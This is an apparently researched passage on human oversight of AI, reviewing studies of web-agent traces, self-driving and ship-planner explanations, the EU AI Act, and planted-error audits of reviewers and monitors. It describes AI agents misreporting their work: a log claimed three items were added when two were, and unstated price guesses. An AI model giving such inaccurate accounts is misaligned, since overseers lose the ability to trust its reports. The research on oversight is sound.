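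In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and looked over the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order. One participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

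The errors were small but changed the result, and the traces contained evidence of many of them. People found the traces long and repetitive, and several looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd. One person noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, the researchers summarised finished tasks in three ways. A flowchart showed the main actions, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the three types of summary, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The checklist took the longest to use.

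People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. This helps explain why the flowchart did worst. It showed that the agent had visited a sensible website and looked for the right kind of page, but the agent usually made its mistake once it got there. A supervisor who checks only that the robot consulted a map, compared two corridors and chose the one that scored better would likewise miss a wrong score.

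The third study tested a new interface that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
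| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people raised two fewer false alarms. They caught as many errors as before, though they seem to have caught them faster. They were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they let through. With so few people, the gain in speed could be chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance might produce.

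The design of the checklist may explain the added confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green tick. The out-of-date closure notice would get a tick too. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in everyday use, when people would be less thorough.

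Even an accurate trace doesn't show what else the agent could have done. Every participant in the third study felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough. One remarked that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. Detours raise the same difficulty. The list of assumptions partly solves this problem. When it includes the assumption that the family lives outside Washington state, for example, readers can see that another price may apply.

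Traces may also come to contain less of the reasoning that matters. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Where written reasons help

The best evidence for written explanations comes from the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from GPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-5 answered six correctly.

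| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's reasons helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which an increase in trust alone would not do. The group that saw these reasons was also the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Nobody answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with it than they would have alone. People still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

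The advantage in total accuracy was statistically significant against every other group. The result for corrected mistakes is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both measures, and one may be a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the problem explains some of the contrast with the visual puzzles. A logic question and its explanation are both in words. If the explanation is that the argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check the passage to see whether it does. An explanation of a visual puzzle turns shapes into words, and the reader has to turn them back into shapes to check it. The panels are in plain view, so checking is still possible, but it takes more effort. The cost-benefit theory would predict this contrast.

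However, the two experiments also used different AIs, and the newer AI may have written better explanations. Its probabilities were worse, because it was often almost certain of a wrong answer, which gives people no reason to look at the alternatives. The experts' reasons were also in words and concerned the same questions, but they helped much less. Evidently the content of the reasons matters, not only whether they are in the same form as the problem, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the content made the difference.

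The MIT Solve experiment avoids some of these problems, because the same model advised the same screeners on both kinds of criterion. The model's rationales made screeners more likely to follow its advice on matters of judgement, but had no clear effect on matters of fact. The result is therefore stronger evidence that unverifiable reasons can do harm than that verifiable ones help.

The results suggest that written reasons help when they direct the reader to something specific that is close at hand and quick to check. When the reader can only judge how sensible the reasons sound, they seem mainly to make the reader more likely to agree with the AI. Most agent traces fall between these two cases, because they contain so much a person could check that people pick out the easy parts. In the third agent study, participants often confirmed the arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere.

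Links to sources can make text easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations with links helped reduce overreliance, although few people opened the sources. People's judgements can also improve without any checking. The explanations of GPT-4o's plans, for example, included the verdict, so people could have relied on it without checking the plans themselves.

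A cleaner test would keep the AI, the questions and the wrong answers the same, and change only how specific the written explanation is. Some participants might read that a robot took corridor A because it was more efficient under current conditions, and others that it did so because a bed was blocking the fifth square of corridor B. In half the cases, the bed would no longer be there. Participants could look at a camera image of corridor B, and the researchers would record who did.

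## Tests with vehicles, ships and professional supervisors

Most participants in the experiments so far sat at a screen with as much time as they liked, and a wrong judgement had little or no consequence for them. Someone who supervises a moving car or ship has limited time to decide, often has years of training, and may face AI mistakes that no researcher planted. Only a few studies, most of them small, have tested explanations under these conditions.

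### A layer of concepts inside a driving network

Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, has tested a car whose neural network outputs the reasons for its decisions as the car drives. Engineers call this kind of deep-learning model a planner because it produces a path for the car. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described the method, called the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), in a preprint. *Nature* published the study in September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

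The original network turns camera and laser data into an internal summary of the scene, and then turns that summary into a path. The researchers put CW-Net in the middle, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, an article from the university department where some of them worked. In simplified form, if h(x) is the summary of scene x, the new network computes

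c = g(h(x))

τ = d(c)

Here g scores each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and d turns the scores into the path τ. The car's display shows the concepts during the drive.

The second line distinguishes CW-Net from an ordinary concept readout, which the later layers may not use. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage of CW-Net acts only on the concepts. So if the score for "close to cyclist" has no effect on the car's path, the final stage gives it no weight, since the decision cannot bypass the concepts.

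Forcing a network to work through a few named concepts could easily make it drive worse. To avoid this, the researchers trained CW-Net to recognise the concepts and, at the same time, to imitate the driving of existing neural planners. The concept training used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving ability was within 1% of that of leading algorithms in benchmark tests. CW-Net copies the planners' faults as well as their skill, so the concept layer doesn't make the car safer by itself.

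The design guarantees that the concept scores influenced the path, but not that each score means what its name suggests. Small differences in a score could carry information about something else, such as the curve of the road, that the last stage has learned to use. A driver reading "close to cyclist" couldn't notice this. The guarantee also doesn't cover all the evidence from the car, because in one of the preprint's three incidents the researchers used a post-hoc variant, which described the planner's state without controlling the path.

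### Why the car stopped

In the tests on a private track, an experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car ran an earlier, experimental planner that generally drove well but had known gaps, so the researchers could expect some odd behaviour.

In one incident, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead that did not exist. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data. Once the researchers knew about the fault, they could predict when the car would stop, and they eventually fixed it.

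Removing the cone had already proved the driver wrong. The display showed the team what to look at next, so they didn't have to remove objects one by one. Its reason was also very easy to check, since anyone in the car could see that the road ahead was empty. "Approaching stopped vehicle" accurately explained the planner's decision but described the road falsely. The hospital planner's report that corridor B is shut is similar, except that the supervisor has to go and look at the corridor to check it.

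The other incident matters more for oversight, because the car did the right thing. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner had detected the cyclist and was stopping for them. But the driver then noticed on the display that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist at all, and became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that the driver was right to do so. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close. MIT AeroAstro says the planner wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the car was detecting the cyclist properly. Both accounts can be true if the car's sensors detected the cyclist but the planning network didn't use that information.

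A supervisor who judged only whether each stop was correct would have approved all of them. In the terms used for the hospital robot, the car's decision was right, but not on the grounds the driver assumed. The planner's decision was wrong, and the backup's was right on sound grounds. The cyclist therefore has only one layer of protection, though the driver believed there were two. Knowing this, a driver can slow down or take over before the emergency brake is needed, and an engineer can repair the planner.

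The display covered only the planner, so it couldn't show that the emergency brake had stopped the car. The clue was that the planner didn't seem to respond to a cyclist in plain view. A missing reason is probably harder to notice than a wrong one. This driver was an experienced professional looking for faults, but a passenger might not have questioned why the car stopped.

These incidents show that a faithful explanation can correct a driver's false belief about a real car, but not how often it would, because the people who built the system chose which incidents to describe and no other driver faced the same situations without the display.

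The online studies provide the comparison that the track tests lack. The preprint's study had 120 participants. According to MIT AeroAstro, the online studies in the published version used real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The experiments on learned policies showed that predicting a decision is different from judging it. But the two tasks are more similar for a safety driver than for the hospital supervisor, because a driver who has to take over before a collision must act on a prediction and can't wait until the decision has proved wrong.

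### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when a self-driving car drives well but its explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people short simulated videos of situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another driver cutting in. Each person watched nine situations in three versions. The car drove correctly and identically in all three, and only its explanation changed. It spoke the explanation aloud and displayed it on the dashboard.

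If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version announced that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, announcing that the car was braking because a cyclist was crossing. The third got both wrong, announcing that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| | Accurate | Right action, wrong reason | Both wrong |
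|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences were statistically significant. A wrong reason alone accounted for more than half of the total fall in every row. Errors about the action lowered satisfaction and confidence more if acting on them would have caused an accident, by a little under half a point on each scale.

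People were also less willing to rely on the car in scenes they rated as more dangerous. At a given level of danger, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving looked difficult, perhaps because they doubted they would drive any better themselves.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the driving never changed. Whether people were unreasonable depends on what produces the explanations. Suppose a car misreads 10% of scenes. If its explanations faithfully reflect how it read the scene, they might contain an error in 90% of the scenes it misreads and in 5% of the others. A passenger who hears a wrong explanation should then estimate a 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%, chance that the car has misread the scene. If a separate program writes the explanations and makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not the car has misread the scene, the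 chance stays at 10%, and the error is a reason to distrust only the program.

The safety driver on Motional's track made the same inference as Kaufman and colleagues' participants. The car had stopped correctly every time, but the driver trusted it less because of what the display showed. The driver's inference was right because the display reflected what the planner was actually using. People in the video study could not tell whether the explanations they heard reflected the car's actual planning, and most passengers cannot either.

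The study's design probably made the effects larger. Everyone saw the same scene with a right and a wrong explanation, which makes the error stand out, and anyone with basic knowledge of driving can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. The participants were young (23.6 on average) and mostly students or people on mailing lists. They couldn't take control of the car, so the second row of the table records what they said they would prefer. Since the car never drove badly, the study didn't test whether explanations help people catch bad driving.

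*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 people in a more realistic setting, with a virtual-reality headset and a driving seat. The car explained its actions aloud. Some explanations were specific enough that they could reveal when the car had misidentified something, such as taking a van for a bus, while others were vague enough to hide every mistake. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations exposed the car's errors. But vague explanations didn't make them feel any safer than specific ones that exposed only a few errors.

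Omeiza and colleagues conclude that explanations should suit the listener. This seems right for a passenger who can't do anything when the vehicle mistakes a van for a bus. They note that information about such mistakes could help a remote operator decide when to take over and help a developer improve the system. An explanation that hides all the errors wouldn't help either of them.

### When to take over a ship

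A ship's supervisor has more time than a car's, and written rules set out which vessel gives way at sea. A ship's officer can therefore often judge a proposed manoeuvre on its merits. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes an experiment that tested how well this works with almost no explanation. Seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea, acted as supervisors of eight ships in a remote centre. When a ship ran into a difficult situation, the supervisor was called to a full-scale simulated bridge and had at least a minute before the ship would begin its manoeuvre.

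The system showed its proposed route on an electronic chart as a dotted red line and gave no reasons. An experienced navigator had actually drawn all the routes. In four of the eight situations, the proposal was deliberately poor. It wouldn't have caused a collision, but a better manoeuvre was available. These proposals were detours in the wider sense, so this is one of the few tests of whether trained people notice such detours under time pressure.

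The researchers compared the supervisors' decisions with the judgement of independent experts, and the supervisors differed widely. One took over in seven of the eight situations, catching all four poor proposals but also overruling three of the four good ones. Another took over only twice, and so caught at most two of the poor proposals. In signal-detection terms, much of the difference between these two seems to come from how readily they objected.

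Results varied as much between situations as between people. In one situation, all seven supervisors took over, and all were right to. In another, five of the seven overruled a good proposal. That situation was hard to interpret because a ferry gave way to a larger ship although the rules entitled it to hold its course. Two of the five brought their ship dangerously close to another vessel, and interviews afterwards showed that they hadn't noticed. A false alarm at sea can thus create the danger that the supervisor is there to prevent, whereas one with the hospital robot wastes a few moves.

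On average, the supervisors rated their understanding of the system's reasoning at 59 out of 100. Those who felt they understood it better didn't judge its proposals noticeably better, although seven people are too few to rule out a link.

In one case, two ships were approaching from the right, and the system proposed passing behind the first and then turning left to leave more room for the second. Supervisors thought the route would cross in front of both. The dotted line on the chart showed where the ship would go but not where the other two would be when it got there, so supervisors had to work out the timing in their heads. Most of them said the system's suggestions were much harder to follow when more than one other ship was involved.

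All seven participants wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which rules the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. A fast-forward would make the manoeuvre much easier to check, though it would be only as accurate as the system's forecast of the other ships. Marking the ships would let a supervisor spot one the system had missed, which is the same kind of help the safety driver got with the cyclist.

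### Showing navigators the system's reasoning

Two later experiments gave navigators this kind of information and measured their situation awareness, which researchers divide into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports a study in which 34 navigators interpreted the displays of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. It was part of a doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which based the displays on observations and interviews with 11 navigators and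 on design workshops with five.

Navigators whose display showed more information had better situation awareness and no greater mental workload. Complex traffic normally made the situation harder to understand, but not when the display gave enough information. However, navigators took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to be careful with such displays where time is short.

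That warning could matter in practice, because in the experiment with seven supervisors, the quickest intervention came 15 seconds after the alert. A display that took longer than that to read would have been too slow for that supervisor. But a supervisor who reads more slowly to take in the reasoning before deciding may be doing what the designers hoped.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, which is what the seven supervisors had asked for. But the layers didn't improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed that participants tended to make decisions passively. Someone who can watch the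 system's forecast play out may be less inclined to work out an alternative.

Neither these experiments nor the one with seven supervisors tested whether explanations lead to better interventions. The seven supervisors had to decide whether to take over, but they all saw the same bare chart. The 34 navigators, who saw different amounts of explanation, only had to interpret the system, and better awareness doesn't necessarily lead to better interventions.

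### Four officers and a contrastive explanation

Jose and colleagues built a program that justifies a ship planner's chosen route by naming the criterion on which it most improves on an alternative. They showed these comparisons to four experienced mariners who held or had held a senior deck officer's certificate. Each watched videos of four encounters, two with a single ship and two with several, and decided whether to accept or decline the planner's manoeuvre. The interface compared the manoeuvre with staying on the original route and with an alternative that a navigator might well have in mind, such as a turn the other way. The videos began some time before the manoeuvre was due, and the mariners could pause and rewind them.

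| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, first encounter | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, second encounter | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the planner's goal, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to accept or decline a manoeuvre. The things they missed included ordinary equipment, such as radar plotting tools or a live camera.

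Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload and could slow them down. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, which would suit both officers. The rescue-robot experiment is a reason for caution, since people often didn't ask for an explanation of a route that should have looked odd to them.

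In the head-on encounter with two ships, three of the four officers rejected the planner's manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different one that breaks a rule of the sea. The planner couldn't negotiate, and it penalised manoeuvres that broke a rule. Its comparison could therefore be accurate and still leave out the option a good officer would consider first. The fourth officer accepted the planner's manoeuvre, and one participant said the comparison had helped them accept it.

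Jose and colleagues didn't set a correct answer for any encounter, so we can't tell which of the four refusals caught a bad decision and which were false alarms. Nor did anyone judge the same encounters without explanations. They also point out that officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. The study is useful mainly for what it shows about the alternatives used for comparison. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one remarked that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, although the planner sometimes offered this as the alternative. Comparing the planner's choice with a manoeuvre that officers rarely make does little to justify it.

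### Experts, deadlines and too few failures

Professional supervisors have knowledge that laypeople don't, and this can change what they use an explanation for. The officers who wanted to call the other ships were judging whether the planner had considered the right options, rather than checking its figures. Few participants in the maze or bird experiments could have done that. But experts can still make mistakes. The two navigators who brought their ships too close to another vessel had years of experience at sea, and had taken over to make things safer.

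Real vehicles also make mistakes that experimenters probably wouldn't think to plant. In a maze test, researchers can create a wrong answer by drawing the path through a wall. In a real vehicle, the planner might ignore a cyclist while another system stops the car in time. Such cases matter for oversight because the car's behaviour reveals little about the mistake, which is likely to go unnoticed unless someone can see what information the planner is using.

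The drawback is that serious mistakes are rare. Detecting a moderate improvement in the share of mistakes people catch takes roughly 150 judgements of wrong decisions for each kind of explanation, as calculated earlier for plans. If a car's planner makes a serious mistake on one stop in 1,000, safety drivers would have to watch about 150,000 stops with each kind of explanation. Researchers therefore use simulators and fill them with difficult situations.

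This creates a different problem, because people adjust to how often the system is wrong. In the simulator with seven supervisors, half of the proposals were poor, so suspicion was useful. If the supervisor who took over in seven of the eight situations behaved the same way on a ship where only one proposal in 100 was poor, that person would catch the poor one but also overrule about 74 of the 99 good ones. At sea, some of those interventions would themselves be dangerous.

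## What the evidence means for human oversight

The EU's AI Act will soon rely on human overseers for high-risk AI systems, those whose mistakes could harm people's health, safety or rights. These include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

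- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must also confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in fields such as law enforcement. This is the only part of the Article that requires people to check a system's output, rather than just be able to check it.

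None of this applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

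The standard on human oversight may matter as much as the Article because, under the Act, a system that follows a published standard is presumed to comply. The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comments until 7 October.

These rules might not cover the hospital robot. Under the amended definition, software that only makes a service more efficient is not a safety component, so the rules probably wouldn't cover a program that just picks the faster corridor, though they could cover one that keeps the robot from running into patients.

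People in the experiments had much of what Article 14 requires and still missed errors. Nearly all of them could reject the AI's answer, but they often had no good way to tell which answers were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but they typically didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some than on others.

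The duty concerning automation bias is especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it requires only awareness, so a provider might only add a warning. In signal-detection terms, a warning is likely to make people object more readily without helping them tell right decisions from wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection, since rejecting good decisions can harm people too. They see a mismatch between responsibility and control, because the provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the organisation using the system controls their workload, training and working conditions, which help cause it. A breach would also be hard to prove, because one wrong approval doesn't establish bias and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

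The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding standard. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. An organisation has to measure results to show that its oversight meets either definition.

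The paper lists a dozen flawed assumptions about oversight, including that explainable AI improves it, but it also recommends making decisions explainable and giving overseers enough time and training. These positions are compatible if explanations are necessary but not sufficient. Without reasons, an overseer may have to redo the whole task, and a heat map may hardly help. The paper covers systems that follow written rules as well as neural networks, so it applies to planners too.

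### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If overseers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence their initial answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before answering. The others answered first, then saw it and could change their answers.

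The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it at the start. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so these figures are also the percentage of AI errors that physicians caught.

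Deciding first gave no visible protection, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but a simple comparison of the last block alone, using the reported averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

This is surprising, because the physicians' first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed. From the second block onwards, those first answers were more accurate than the answers they gave with the AI's help. In the last block, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, so some physicians must have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

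Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Physicians' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed them.

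Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Physicians working with the AI did not meet both standards in any block. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than they would have done without it.

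The trial was an extreme case, since few systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 decisions. The AI also gave a one-word answer with no reasons, so a physician who disagreed had only the recording to help decide who was right.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's choice might work better if the explanation then addresses any disagreement. If the hospital supervisor picks corridor B before learning that the robot chose A, the explanation can focus on why the robot chose A rather than B. It can compare the planner's scores for both routes or show that there is a bed on the fifth square of B. Researchers could test this by adding explanations that compare the two choices to the same study design, using a task that a planner can do.

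### Giving the overseer an AI assistant

AI can also help people check AI decisions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a language model was lying. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

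Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, so someone who could always tell which answer to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale, without showing which it had ranked first. In the other, a different model, Gemini, split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

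| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% to 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% |

With both kinds of help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, but total accuracy barely changed because they did better on the questions the AI got right. For the possible answers, accuracy rose 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions the AI got right and fell 16.1 points on the 34.7% it got wrong, a net change of about −0.8 points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, total accuracy would have risen by about 5 points. The help would then have looked successful, even though people would have corrected just as small a share of the AI's mistakes.

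In a study by Shi and colleagues, people who chose from a list of answers rarely picked the right one when it was on the list but wasn't the leading answer. They picked it 11% of the time on one set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about values, which is worse than picking at random. Shi and colleagues had hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the leading answer was wrong. People couldn't see the ranking, which suggests that they found the wrong answers, or the reasons for them, more convincing.

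The comparison is observational, so differences between the people in each group may explain part of the drop. Shi and colleagues also identified the AI's mistakes from its separate answers to the same questions, which didn't always match the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, where accuracy fell by 26 points with the possible answers, the assistant couldn't search the web but the AI used for comparison could. But people also did worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, where the danger was plain. They recognised 89.7% without help, 81.2% with the possible answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

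Combining the person's and the AI's answers afterwards didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the two, for example by comparing their confidence. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each one scored on average 0.3 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

An assistant that points to evidence may do better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking whether court files met legal requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34% faster with an assistant that gave citations than without it. That gain is in overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they caught the assistant's mistakes. Still, a citation, unlike a rationale without sources, lets the reviewer read something that may contradict the assistant. Shi and colleagues likewise describe earlier work in which people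 relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can't use these figures to find out how well its own supervisors do, because in ordinary use nobody knows how many mistakes went unnoticed. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three live experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The person often spotted problems that required scientific judgement, while the agents often found faults through code and logs. These counts can't include errors that neither the person nor the agents noticed, so the true percentages may be lower.

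An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the example of the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. The paper proposes that AI companies measure how reliably their whole review process catches problems with AI agents, including any that automatic monitors miss.

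Measuring the whole process matters because losses at each stage compound. Suppose monitors cover 90% of what the agents do and flag 80% of the problems there, and human reviewers recognise 60% of the flagged problems. The process then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%, of all problems, whereas testing the reviewers alone would give a figure of 60%.

The hospital could start in a simulator, then plant errors in a small share of live decisions and keep the robot from acting on any planted errors that supervisors approve. About 92 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points. If supervisors review 1,000 decisions a week and 1 in 100 contains a planted error, this would take just over nine weeks. The hospital would need to plant a separate 92 detours, which are harder to notice.

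The test should also record false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which planted faults to test AI judges, makes the same point about judges that flag many correct actions. It also found that combining six judges raised a score for telling faulty actions from correct ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, because their mistakes largely overlapped.

In a test of supervisors, choosing which errors to include is harder than doing the arithmetic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information, not inserted mistakes. Detours can be hidden by omission too, since an explanation may say nothing false but leave out the better route. A test made up only of inserted mistakes would probably make supervisors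 look better than they are.

A planted error should also come with the explanation the system would actually give for it. This is fairly easy with a planner. An engineer can mark corridor B as shut in a copy of the planner's model and rerun the planner, which produces a needless trip along A and an accurate account of why the planner chose it. With a neural network, the engineer has to either find a situation where the network makes a mistake or invent both the mistake and the explanation. If the engineer invents them, the test only shows how people respond to the kind of mistakes the engineer imagined.

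Planting errors may make supervisors more alert, since they come across more errors than they otherwise would. That is a benefit, but it means the hospital can't assume the catch rate will stay the same if it stops planting them.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do about a bad result. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of oversight before high-risk systems are approved. The author argued that if people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. In an experiment the author cites, people didn't learn to ignore poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If that is typical, an organisation can't count on supervisors to improve just by doing the job.

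### Whether oversight can be made to work

Researchers disagree about how effective human oversight can be. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers build AI agents today makes people less able to oversee them. Agents produce more plans, actions and text than anyone can review, and they ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills they would need to recognise a mistake. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to step in as systems become more capable. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may reinforce itself if developers train later systems on people's careless approvals.

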